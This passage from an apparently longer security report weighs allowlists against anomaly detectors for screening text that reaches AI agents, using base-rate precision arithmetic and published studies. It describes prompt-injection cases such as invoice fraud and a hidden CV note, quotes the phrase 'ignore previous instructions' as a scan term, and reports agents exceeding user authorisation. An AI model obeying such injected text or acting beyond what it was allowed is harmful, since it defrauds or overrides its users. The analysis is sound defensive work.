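The researchers compared this with a method that stores every normal connection and flags anything more than a tiny distance from all of them. This method detected every attack without a false alarm. However, the normal connections in the test were the same ones it had stored, so false alarms were almost impossible. The method was close to an allowlist of exact items, because a new connection would have passed only if it was almost identical to a stored one.

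Negative selection stores detectors for nonself, so it tends to miss attacks when those detectors have gaps in their coverage. A program that stores normal items instead raises a false alarm when a legitimate item is missing from its store. If it stored normal emails, for example, it would refuse many legitimate new ones.

In *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, another paper from 2005, Stibor, Mohr and colleagues found that both methods needed examples of attacks as well as normal data to become highly accurate. This undermines the main reason for using negative selection, which is that it is supposed to learn from normal data alone. A one-class support vector machine, a standard statistical method that draws a boundary around normal data, did not need examples of attacks.

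### Danger theory

Even a perfect detector of nonself would raise many unnecessary alarms, because many foreign things are harmless. The body tolerates food and helpful gut bacteria, and a company wants to hear from new customers. Hofmeyr and Forrest accepted that the immune system's real task is to distinguish harmful nonself from everything else.

Danger theory, which the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed in 1994, is one explanation of how the body does this. It holds that injured cells release alarm signals, and that the immune system responds to these signals more than to foreignness itself. In 2003, Uwe Aickelin and colleagues proposed applying this idea to intrusion detection. Their detector would respond when suspicious activity coincided with signs of damage, such as abnormal memory use. In a survey of artificial immune systems, Garrett treats those inspired by danger theory as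 a new type alongside negative selection.

The confirmation rule in LISYS is a simple version of this, in which a person supplies the second signal. Hofmeyr and Forrest suggested replacing the person with automatic measures of damage, such as a drop in the computer's performance.

Danger theory would help with a security newsletter that quotes a prompt injection, because text that causes no damage would raise no alarm. But it is hard to use for deciding what to admit, because the damage occurs only after the text has entered the agent's context. A fraudulent payment also leaves the computer running normally, so the program might have no sign of damage to measure.

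A screen for agents would need an earlier sign of danger. It could first give the text to a model without tools and check whether that model starts following instructions in the text. The classifier that Abdelnabi and colleagues built from a model's internal activity looks for a similar sign.

### AgentAntibody

In *AGENTANTIBODY* (August 2026), Weng, Feng and colleagues apply ideas from the immune system to prompt injection. Their system, AgentAntibody, targets requests that fit the user's task but break a rule the user never stated. In their example, a user asks an agent to handle requests for a financial report, and someone outside the company emails asking for a copy. Sending it would complete the task, but this user expects the agent to ask before sharing internal documents with outsiders.

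The system keeps a library of patterns called antibodies. A language model first picks out every passage in the outside text that could influence the agent, whether or not it looks hostile. The model then describes what each passage is meant to make the agent do, how it presents the request, and how the request relates to the user's goal. The description leaves out names, addresses and amounts so that a pattern learned from one email can match a differently worded one.

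The program then retrieves the most similar antibodies from the library. For each of them, a model scores how well the three parts of the description match, from 0 to 1. If the scores are *a*, *b* and *c*, the overall match is

*C* = *G* × (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3.

The factor *G* depends on conditions stored with the antibody. Some describe the unsafe situation, and others describe exceptions. *G* is 0 if any exception holds. Otherwise, it is the share of the unsafe-situation conditions that hold, or 1 if the antibody has none. The antibody matches if *C* reaches its threshold.

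For the financial report, the three scores are 1, 0.75 and 1. Both unsafe conditions hold, because the report is internal and the user has not authorised sending it outside. *C* is therefore 0.92, above the threshold of 0.75. If the user had approved this disclosure, an exception would apply and *C* would be 0.

Each antibody also specifies a response, which can be to remove the passage, block a particular action, change the agent's plan or ask the user. In this example, the agent finds the report but asks for approval before sending it. If no antibody matches, the text passes unchanged.

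### Learning from the user's labels

A user can label an agent's action as a successful attack or as a false positive, where the system interfered with something harmless. If an attack succeeded and no antibody matched, the program creates a new antibody from it. If one matched but failed to stop the attack, the program first strengthens the response and may also make the antibody match more readily. After a false positive, it narrows the antibody, for example by adding an exception.

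When the system blocks something and the user gives no label, it records the event and may add a condition only if the same evidence recurs in several incidents. This keeps it from treating its own decisions as proof of what the user wants. Before the system saves any change, a validator (another language model call) removes details such as names and web addresses. It also checks that a new antibody would have caught the original attack and would still match a reworded version of it.

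AgentAntibody creates a pattern only after a user confirms that an attack succeeded, so despite its immune vocabulary it does not use negative selection, which never needs to see an attack. It is closer to the memory detectors in LISYS, or to signatures that describe behaviour instead of exact words. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether a detector trained only on normal text would work.

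### Tests of AgentAntibody

Weng and colleagues built a 200-case benchmark, LatentBoundaryBench, for requests that break unstated rules. It has one agent that handles documents and another that makes payments, with two rules for each:

| Agent | Action that needs the user's confirmation |
|---|---|
| Documents | Sending non-public material outside the organisation |
| Documents | Sending project files to someone who is not on the project |
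| Payments | Paying someone for the first time |
| Payments | Paying a known recipient an unusually large amount |

The benchmark contains 160 attacks and 40 harmless cases. Each attack comes with a legitimate request that uses the same tool, so an agent can't score well by refusing both. The agents can look up facts, such as whether a payee is new, but not the rules. Two people wrote the cases with help from AI, and two others checked them. The checkers agreed on 196 of the 200 cases, and the writers redesigned the ten that at least one checker had rejected.

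With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 99.4% of these attacks succeeded without a defence, and 2.5% succeeded with AgentAntibody, which began with an empty library. With AgentAntibody, the agent still completed 99.0% of the legitimate requests. PIGuard, the attack-trained classifier, stopped none of the attacks, presumably because an ordinary request for a document or payment doesn't resemble the injections it was trained on. MELON, another defence, reduced attack success to 3.8%, but the agent then completed only 3.5% of its tasks.

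The researchers also measured how quickly the system learned, using AgentDojo, AgentDyn and their own benchmark. Each simulated agent faced 80 attacks one after another, and the library changed only after each attack had ended. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the cumulative attack success rate fell from 35.0% after the first five attacks to 6.1% after all 80. The final figure includes the early successes, and the rate for the last 75 attacks alone was about 4%. By the end, each library held an average of 2.44 antibodies.

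Such a small library may have been enough because the attacks within each benchmark were similar. In the researchers' own benchmark, for instance, each agent had only two rules to learn. A real inbox would probably contain more varied attacks, and the system would have to learn each new kind from a failure.

In further tests, storing the exact words of past attacks in the library instead of general patterns raised the attack success rate on the new benchmark from 2.5% to 100%. When the system stopped the whole task after every match, instead of blocking one action or asking one question, attacks succeeded no more often than before, but the share of tasks completed during attacks fell from 57.5% to 13.8% on AgentDojo and from 99.0% to 21.0% on the new benchmark.

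Users can also start with a small set of general patterns, which the researchers call a vaccine. Three volunteers wrote these patterns without seeing the attacks. After 80 attacks, only 2.0% had succeeded with the vaccine. In some settings, though, the vaccine increased interference with harmless work. On AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini and no attacks, the agent completed 42.5% of tasks with the vaccine and 53.3% without it.

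Weng and colleagues caution that a text that matches nothing in the library may still be harmful. Without a vaccine, the first attack of each kind may therefore succeed, and the system can learn from it only if the user notices. In the experiments, the benchmark's scoring program supplied the labels, up to ten of each type for each simulated agent, and it recognised every successful attack immediately. A clerk, by contrast, might discover a fraudulent payment weeks later, after the agent had made several more. The researchers also did not test attackers who knew how the system worked and adjusted their messages to avoid a match.

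## Why rare attacks make most alarms false

The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends on both the detector and how common attacks are. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of people with a disease and 99% of people without it. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, testing a million people produces 99 true positives and 9,999 false positives. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. This surprises many people because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

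### Precision and the base rate

Let π be the base rate of attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Of all incoming items, a share π*d* are attacks that the detector flags, and a share (1 − π)*f* are harmless items that it flags. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged item is an attack is

precision = π*d* / [π*d* + (1 − π)*f*].

The same relationship is easier to use as a ratio:

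real alarms / false alarms = [π/(1 − π)] × (*d*/*f*).

The first factor is the odds that an item is an attack before the detector examines it. A flag multiplies those odds by *d*/*f*. If a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items, *d*/*f* is 90, so at least half of its alarms will be real only if there is at least one attack for every 90 harmless items.

Raising the detection rate *d* can't help much, because it cannot exceed 100%. Going from 90% to 100% increases the ratio of real to false alarms by only a ninth, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value increases the ratio tenfold.

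### Axelsson's computer network

Axelsson applied the formula to an imaginary site with a few dozen computers and users. Each day, the site produces a million audit records, which are log entries of what users and programs do. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 records in a million contain traces of intrusions.

Suppose a detector flags all 20 hostile records and 1 in every 100,000 harmless ones. That gives about 10 false alarms, so two thirds of its alarms will be real. If it catches only 70% of the hostile records, 58% of its alarms will be real. If it catches all 20 but flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only 2% of its alarms will be real.

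A lack of alarms is also weak evidence. Since 99.998% of the records are harmless, almost every unflagged record would be harmless even if the detector missed both intrusions.

Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests of intrusion detectors. Several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, including the only ones in the comparison that looked for unusual user behaviour. Others came close to the required rate, including one that modelled sequences of system calls, which vary little in normal use.

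### Injections on the public web

To use the formula for an AI agent, a company needs to know how often the agent encounters injections. Khodayari and Acharya provide a starting point for web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They found matches at 20,350 of 1.2 billion addresses. They then reviewed the matches, labelling similar ones together, to separate instructions aimed at AI systems from tutorials, code samples and news articles. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million.

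The phrase search shows how hard it is to reach high precision at this base rate. It matched 10,674 pages that had no confirmed injection, a false-positive rate of about 9 per million, slightly below the 1 in 100,000 in Axelsson's example. Even so, more than half of the pages it matched were false alarms.

Site operators placed 80.6% of the confirmed injections on their own sites. Third parties whose content the sites host, such as employers advertising jobs, placed 17.6%, and users placed 1.8% in comments and similar posts. Many of the operators wanted to keep AI systems away from their content rather than harm agent users.

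The base rate therefore depends on what the company counts as an attack. Khodayari and Acharya added injections from two search engines for internet-connected computers, bringing their collection to 15,387. More than half were meant to make an AI system produce garbage, such as endless random numbers. Only 13, on 10 pages, were meant to extract data. If the company counted only data theft, the base rate in this collection would be below 1 in 100 million pages.

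The figure of 8 per million is a lower bound because the phrase list misses injections in other languages, disguised text, and requests that use none of the listed phrases, such as the polite email about a new auditor. The scan also did not cover images or most pages behind a login. A malicious site could also show an injection only to AI agents and send the archive's crawler an ordinary page.

However, some of these injections would never reach an agent. About 45% were in HTTP headers that site operators had set, which carry technical information alongside a page. A tool that extracts only the page's text would discard them.

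Google described its own search of Common Crawl in *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026. Most of the first matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection, so Google had Gemini assess each match and people review the results. It found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but did not publish the share of pages that contained them. If all injections had increased that much since the earlier scan, the base rate would still be only about 11 per million.

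### The assistant's daily alarms

Neither scan covers email, so the web figure is only a rough guide for the company in the earlier examples. At 8 attacks per million items, its assistant, which receives 10,000 items a day, would receive an attack about every 12 days. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 100 false alarms a day and one real alarm every two weeks, or nearly 1,400 false alarms for each real one.

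For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 7 per million. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher, a tester would have to run the detector on more than 400,000 harmless items without a false alarm. If the company in the earlier example got no false alarms on the 5,000 emails it set aside, that would show only that the rate was probably below 0.06%. At 0.06%, about 1% of alarms would be real.

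The 1% rate may also be too optimistic for some kinds of text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with nearly perfect scores on its standard test still flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from outside sources.

### Long documents and long tasks

A false-positive rate has to refer to a particular unit, such as a sentence, a document or a whole task. If a detector checks *N* pieces of harmless text and has a probability *p* of flagging each one, the probability that it flags at least one is

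1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

assuming that its errors are independent.

This matters for detectors that score a document in short windows. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called DeFuse, a classifier trained to find injections that wait for a later cue, such as the user saying "thanks". DeFuse scores 15-word windows that start five words apart, and gives the document the highest score of any window. A 2,000-word document has about 400 windows. If each harmless window had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, DeFuse would flag 98% of harmless documents of that length.

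The researchers measured the effect on emails cut to different lengths, using DeFuse's default threshold. The last column below applies the formula to the rate they measured at 20 words:

| Words in document | Windows | Harmless documents flagged | Predicted by the formula |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | – |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 45% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

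The measured rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words, so the detector tends to make the same errors on them. It still flagged every harmless document of 2,000 words.

A threshold set on short documents can fail on long ones for the same reason. Szczepaniak and colleagues chose a threshold to flag 5% of harmless emails (median length 200 words) from the energy company Enron. At that threshold, DeFuse flagged 46.0% of Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of US government reports. When they repeated the test with every document cut to 100 words, the rates fell to 8.5% and 5.5%, so length caused most of the difference.

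To keep the false-positive rate for a whole document at α, the developer can set the rate for each window at

1 − (1 − α)^(1/*N*).

Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% for a document with 398 windows requires a rate of about 1 in 40,000 per window. A stricter threshold usually misses more attacks, but only slightly more in this test. With the threshold high enough to flag none of the 500 harmless 2,000-word documents, DeFuse still caught 96.8% of the attacks, though these came from the same generator as its training data. In a separate test on 100-word documents, with attacks built from unfamiliar components, it caught 88.0% of attacks and flagged 4.7% of harmless documents.

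False alarms also accumulate over a task. Suppose the assistant reads 20 harmless emails and web pages to answer one question, and the detector has a 1% chance of flagging each. It will flag at least one of them in 18% of such tasks. If the system stops at any flag, the clerk will lose all of those tasks.

Reading more items has little effect on precision as long as false alarms remain uncommon, because each new item may also contain an attack. Splitting one email into more windows reduces precision, because it creates more chances for a false alarm without making the email more likely to contain an attack.

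### High AUROC with low precision

Developers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, so a detector has the same AUROC whether attacks make up half of the items or one in a million.

Abbasi and colleagues examined what this means for detectors that review an agent's finished sessions for signs that an injection has hijacked it. These detectors run too late to keep hostile text out of the agent's context, but the same formula applies to their alarms. In the eleven earlier evaluations the researchers reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test data, and none of the evaluations tested what happened when that share changed.

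The researchers trained a simple statistical model on simulated sessions, using features such as which tools the agent called and how many steps it took. Its AUROC was 0.879, so a randomly chosen hijacked session had an 87.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But if 20 of 1,000 sessions are hijacked, a hijacked session will, on average, score lower than about 119 of the 980 harmless ones.

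At the threshold the researchers chose, the model caught 77.1% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of harmless ones. About half of the sessions in the test data were hijacked, and around 80% of the model's alarms were correct. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, with about 12 false alarms for each real one. If 0.1% were hijacked, 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

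A second model's AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.936, but its precision at a 2% attack rate was about three times as high, at 0.238. It flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions, although it also caught fewer hijacked ones. A company choosing between detectors therefore needs to know each one's false-positive rate at the threshold it will use, which AUROC does not provide.

Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The first model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of those meant to be hard to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all difficult.

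AlignmentCheck, Meta's monitor of agents' actions, also had low precision despite its high AUROC on AgentDojo. When an open Llama model made the judgments, AlignmentCheck's built-in decision rule flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions, so its precision would be 0.096 if 2% of sessions were hijacked. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision rose to 0.32 on AgentDojo but was only 0.054 on the simulated sessions.

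One detector in the study read the full text of each session and raised no false alarms on the simulated sessions. Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to standard phrasing in the generated data, which revealed whether a session had been hijacked.

### Companies under attack

An average over the web may greatly understate the risk to a particular company. Fraudsters choose their targets, as in the invoice campaign aimed at financial controllers. Axelsson suggested that intrusions might have to reach 30% or more of activity before the problem disappeared, but the formula sets a much lower bar. Half of the alarms are real once the base rate is roughly *f*/*d*. The table shows precision for a detector that catches 90% of attacks:

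| Base rate of attacks | 1% of harmless items flagged | 0.1% flagged | 0.001% flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 per million | 0.07% | 0.7% | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 65% | 95% | 99.9% |

With a 1% false-positive rate, the company would need to receive about 110 attacks a day for half of its alarms to be real. A mass campaign could briefly reach that number. If 200 hostile emails arrived in one day, the detector would flag about 180 of them, and roughly two thirds of that day's alarms would be real. The sudden rise in alarms would itself be a warning.

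A careful fraudster who sends a single convincing email hardly changes the base rate. Even if false alarms were independent, their number would commonly vary by about ten from day to day, so one more would not stand out. A company can therefore face serious attacks while nearly all of its alarms are false.

### Pages that agents choose to visit

Injections are more common on some sites than others, so an agent's exposure depends on which sites it visits. Khodayari and Acharya found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates on those ranked below 100,000. Sites for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services had elevated rates even at some higher ranks, while banking and air travel sites had relatively low rates. An agent that compares products in small online shops may therefore encounter far more injections than the average rate would imply, and one that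 reads only major news sites may encounter fewer.

Even a large difference might not make most alarms real. If a shopping agent encountered injections 100 times as often as the average, only about 7% of alarms from a detector with the same 90% and 1% rates would be real.

False alarms also depend on which pages an agent reads. An agent that researches computer security will read many of the articles about prompt injection that Google's scan matched by mistake, so its detector may have a much higher false-positive rate than the same detector on a shopping agent. A company should measure both rates on the kind of text its own agent reads.

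### When false alarms are cheap

Axelsson wanted most alarms to be real because a person had to investigate them and might otherwise start ignoring them. A program that only runs another check on flagged text can tolerate much lower precision. Acting on every flag is worthwhile if

loss prevented by a real alarm / cost of a false alarm > number of false alarms per real alarm.

Suppose every attack on the company were an invoice fraud for $88,000 that would succeed unless the detector stopped it. With nearly 1,400 false alarms for each real one, the detector would be worth using if a false alarm cost less than about $64. If the agent or a clerk would have stopped 98% of the frauds anyway, the limit would fall to about $1.30. An automatic check by a second model could easily cost less than that, but a clerk's time or a lost order would probably cost more.

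A second check can also increase precision. Suppose it also flags 90% of the attacks that the first detector flagged, but only 1% of the harmless items. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, the ratio of real to false alarms increases by another factor of 90. About 6% of the remaining alarms will be real, up from 0.07%, and the company will get about one false alarm a day instead of 100. Together, the checks will catch 81% of attacks.

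The improvement will be smaller if both checks make the same mistakes. For example, both might wrongly flag a security newsletter that quotes an injection. Two checks that look for different things are less likely to share errors than two classifiers trained on similar examples. Google asked Gemini whether suspicious text belonged to the document's narrative or seemed out of place, which is different from checking for typical injection phrases.

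Allowlists also refuse more harmless items than attacks when attacks are rare. If the company's allowlist refused 500 harmless items a day and stopped every attack, it would refuse about 6,200 harmless items for each attack. But nobody needs to investigate each refusal as a possible attack, because refusals are not alarms.

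## What wrong refusals cost and who bears the cost

Because attacks are rare, almost everything an allowlist refuses is harmless. Suppose the company's list covers 90% of the 10,000 items that arrive each day, so it refuses 1,000. At the web's rate of injections, the list would refuse about 12,500 items for each attack it stopped, even if every attack came from an unlisted source. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate refuses about 100 harmless items a day, and the list would have to cover 99% of items to refuse that few.

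In the earlier example, 40 of the detector's 100 false alarms were useful items, so the allowlist would make fewer wrong refusals only if less than 4% of the 1,000 items it refused were useful. That could be true of an inbox where most unlisted mail is advertising. It is unlikely for web pages, because an agent mostly requests pages it expects to use.

On numbers alone, then, the detector usually wins. The case for the allowlist has to rest on its errors being easier to live with.

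### One correction per source

Anyone who reads an allowlist can tell in advance which senders it will block. A refusal can be explained in one line, such as "this address is not in the supplier register", and one correction covers everything the source sends afterwards. If an administrator takes ten minutes to check and add a supplier that later sends 50 invoices, the work averages 12 seconds per invoice.

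A detector's errors are more scattered than an allowlist's. It may pass a supplier's email on Monday and block another on Tuesday because the second describes an unfamiliar product. Releasing the blocked email doesn't prevent the same error on Wednesday unless someone also retrains the detector or makes an exception for that supplier. Someone also has to review each flagged email, since it might be a real attack, whereas an administrator can ignore an allowlist's refusals until somebody complains.

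The two methods also burden different people. An allowlist mainly hurts outsiders the company does not know yet. A new supplier waiting for payment has to find someone to ask about it, and the owner of a web page never learns that an agent could not read it. An anomaly detector takes up the time of the staff who review its flags and delays people who write unusually, like the supplier who invoices in Portuguese. The security team that chooses the screen may bear little of either burden, so it has less reason to notice when the screen is too strict.

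### When the useful source is unknown

Research tasks are the hardest case for an allowlist, because nobody knows beforehand which pages will hold the answer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. When ChatGPT searched the web, it received an average of 43 addresses per prompt. The ten most common domains supplied only 21.3% of its results, so an allowlist of those ten domains would have refused about 34 of the 43 addresses.

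The ten domains included Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can post. Such a list would block thousands of harmless sites while allowing two where a stranger could easily plant an injection. A company also couldn't copy a list from one chatbot to another, because neither site appeared in Claude's search results.

Losing a search result does not always harm the answer. ChatGPT cited only 13.3% of the URLs it received, and it favoured popular sites, which an allowlist is more likely to include. But uncited pages also contributed to answers. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the chatbot had retrieved but not cited.

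A longer list would help, but it would have to be very long. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries, many about trending topics, to six AI search services and to Google and Bing. The results came from 124,287 domains, more than two for every query. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each domain would need over 10,000 hours. A company's assistant would get a narrower range of questions, but new questions would keep leading to new sites.

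Fewer than 0.4% of the domains had been marked as malicious by at least two security vendors. Those ratings mostly concern threats such as malware, not prompt injection, but they too suggest that an unlisted site is nearly always harmless.

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of pages would flag at least one page in about 35% of searches that return 43 pages. It would remove less than half a page per search on average, and the agent could usually answer from the rest if the system dropped only the flagged pages and let the task continue. The allowlist's refusals would still be predictable and easy to explain, but correcting them would achieve little, because the agent would have finished the task by the time someone approved the site and might never need that site again.

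### Alarms that analysts stop believing

Security analysts have long dealt with false alarms. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often raised false positives. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate.

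Most of those alarms were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly matches a pattern but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database. Every sale set off the alarm for SQL injection, and the analysts could not safely turn that alarm off. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites figures from another operations centre, where real attacks caused 0.01% of alarms and 49% were correct matches on activity with a business explanation.

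A security newsletter that quotes a prompt injection is harmless, but even a more accurate detector of injection text would flag it because it contains such text.

Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they lost trust in commercial tools that gave no reason for an alarm. They had more respect for rules they had written for their own organisation. This gives some support to the idea that people tolerate an allowlist's errors better than a detector's, although the study did not compare the two. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts. They mention an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues in which analysts did not consider false positives a major problem.

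Distrust can also lead staff to weaken a tool. When intruders put malware on the network of the American retailer Target in 2013, a detection tool raised an alarm, but the security team in Minneapolis did not act. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically if Target's staff had not switched that feature off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most operations centres avoid automatic responses because a mistaken one could disrupt the business.

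Analysts can judge individual alarms fairly well. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one operations centre real alarms from their own systems. The employees' verdicts were correct in 83% of cases, but they could seldom give a correct reason. Their decisions are therefore hard to turn into rules, because writing a rule requires the reason as well as the verdict.

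### People who approve too much

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

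The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Testers stopped a command that the classifier would have allowed in only six cases, so using both would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic makes the classifier and commissioned the study, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, but this figure proves little because most requests are harmless. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but wanted more independent evidence of how well the classifier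 protects against prompt injection.

People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. The session was short and the requests were in plain language. More than a third of the actions went beyond the task, so participants often had reason to refuse. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command after a long run of harmless ones, which is closer to what a person screening for rare injections would face.

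Another group in Yan's experiment could set standing rules before they began. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. When asked about out-of-bounds actions, they approved two thirds of them, and overall the group blocked only 40% of out-of-bounds actions.

Some users approve an agent's requests for permission without looking closely, and others turn the requests off. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without looking closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking.

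### Asking a clerk about held emails

All of these studies concern actions, but a company that holds suspicious content for a person to check depends on the same kind of attention. At 30 seconds per item, a clerk would need more than eight hours a day to check the 1,000 items the allowlist refuses, and about 50 minutes to check the detector's 100 false alarms. Either queue would contain a real attack roughly once every two weeks. If the clerk caught only 5 to 17% of attacks, as Anthropic's testers did, the checks would mostly add delay.

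Clerks might do better than that because they know the company's suppliers. But they also want invoices paid, and they cannot see instructions invisible to human readers unless the program shows them the extracted text. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of the participants noticed an attack. They saw the agent's work and were not looking for hostile text, so a clerk checking a held email would have a better chance. The researchers concluded that warnings work best when they interrupt the user and are easy to check.

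Checking a source takes much less effort than judging a text. A clerk can look up in a few seconds whether Acme is a supplier. To decide whether an email is meant to manipulate the assistant, the clerk has to read all of it, and may still not know. People may also look harder at decisions they make less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its requests to take individual actions, although a plan may simply give them more to disagree with. Approving a supplier once is more like approving a plan than an individual action.

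If the clerk does have to judge an email, the screen should show what would happen next, such as "the assistant will pay $4,200 to Acme". In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers who saw the consequence of an agent's action decided faster than reviewers who saw a log with the same evidence. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be sure of that difference.

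The company should be wary of building its allowlist from the clerk's approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A program that lists a sender after five approved emails might therefore list one whose emails the clerk approved only out of tiredness.

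### Making a false alarm cheap

Another approach is to accept that the screen will make mistakes and reduce the harm from each one. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with automatic checks. Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it later became the built-in starting mode on every plan.

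Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of defense. The first is a probe that scans each tool output before it enters the context. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for, but doesn't block it. A false alarm therefore barely affects the user, because the agent can still read the page. Because the probe only warns, real injections also reach the agent, but the second layer may still stop them.

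The second layer is a classifier that checks actions, such as running a command or sending data. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs, so instructions injected into a web page cannot reach it directly. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same evidence and makes the final decision.

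| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also releases about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught in real use. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on only 52 cases. These cases came from sessions in which the agent itself exceeded what the user had authorised, not from injections. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

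When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands over to a person. A session of harmless actions would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. Even with both stages, if every false alarm ended the session instead of prompting a retry, more than half of all sessions with 200 harmless actions would end early, assuming the errors were independent.

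Other tests of auto mode also favoured it, but they are hard to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic hired, made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so this test could hardly show how much the extra checks helped.

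Retries are less useful for incoming content than for actions. An agent that cannot run one command can often try another, and one that loses a web page can often find a similar one. An emailed invoice, however, may have no substitute. The assistant could look for the amount in the order database, but if the details exist only in the refused email, someone has to release that email.

### Exceptions that accumulate

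The usual remedy for a recurring false alarm is an exception, which tells the detector to ignore a particular program, sender or phrase. Dhananjeyan and U tracked exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. Contributors added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years.

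The researchers suggest that exceptions last because people usually re-examine a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exception prevents that alarm. They found no measurable difference in how long exceptions lasted between rules that were the collection's only defence against a technique and rules that other rules backed up.

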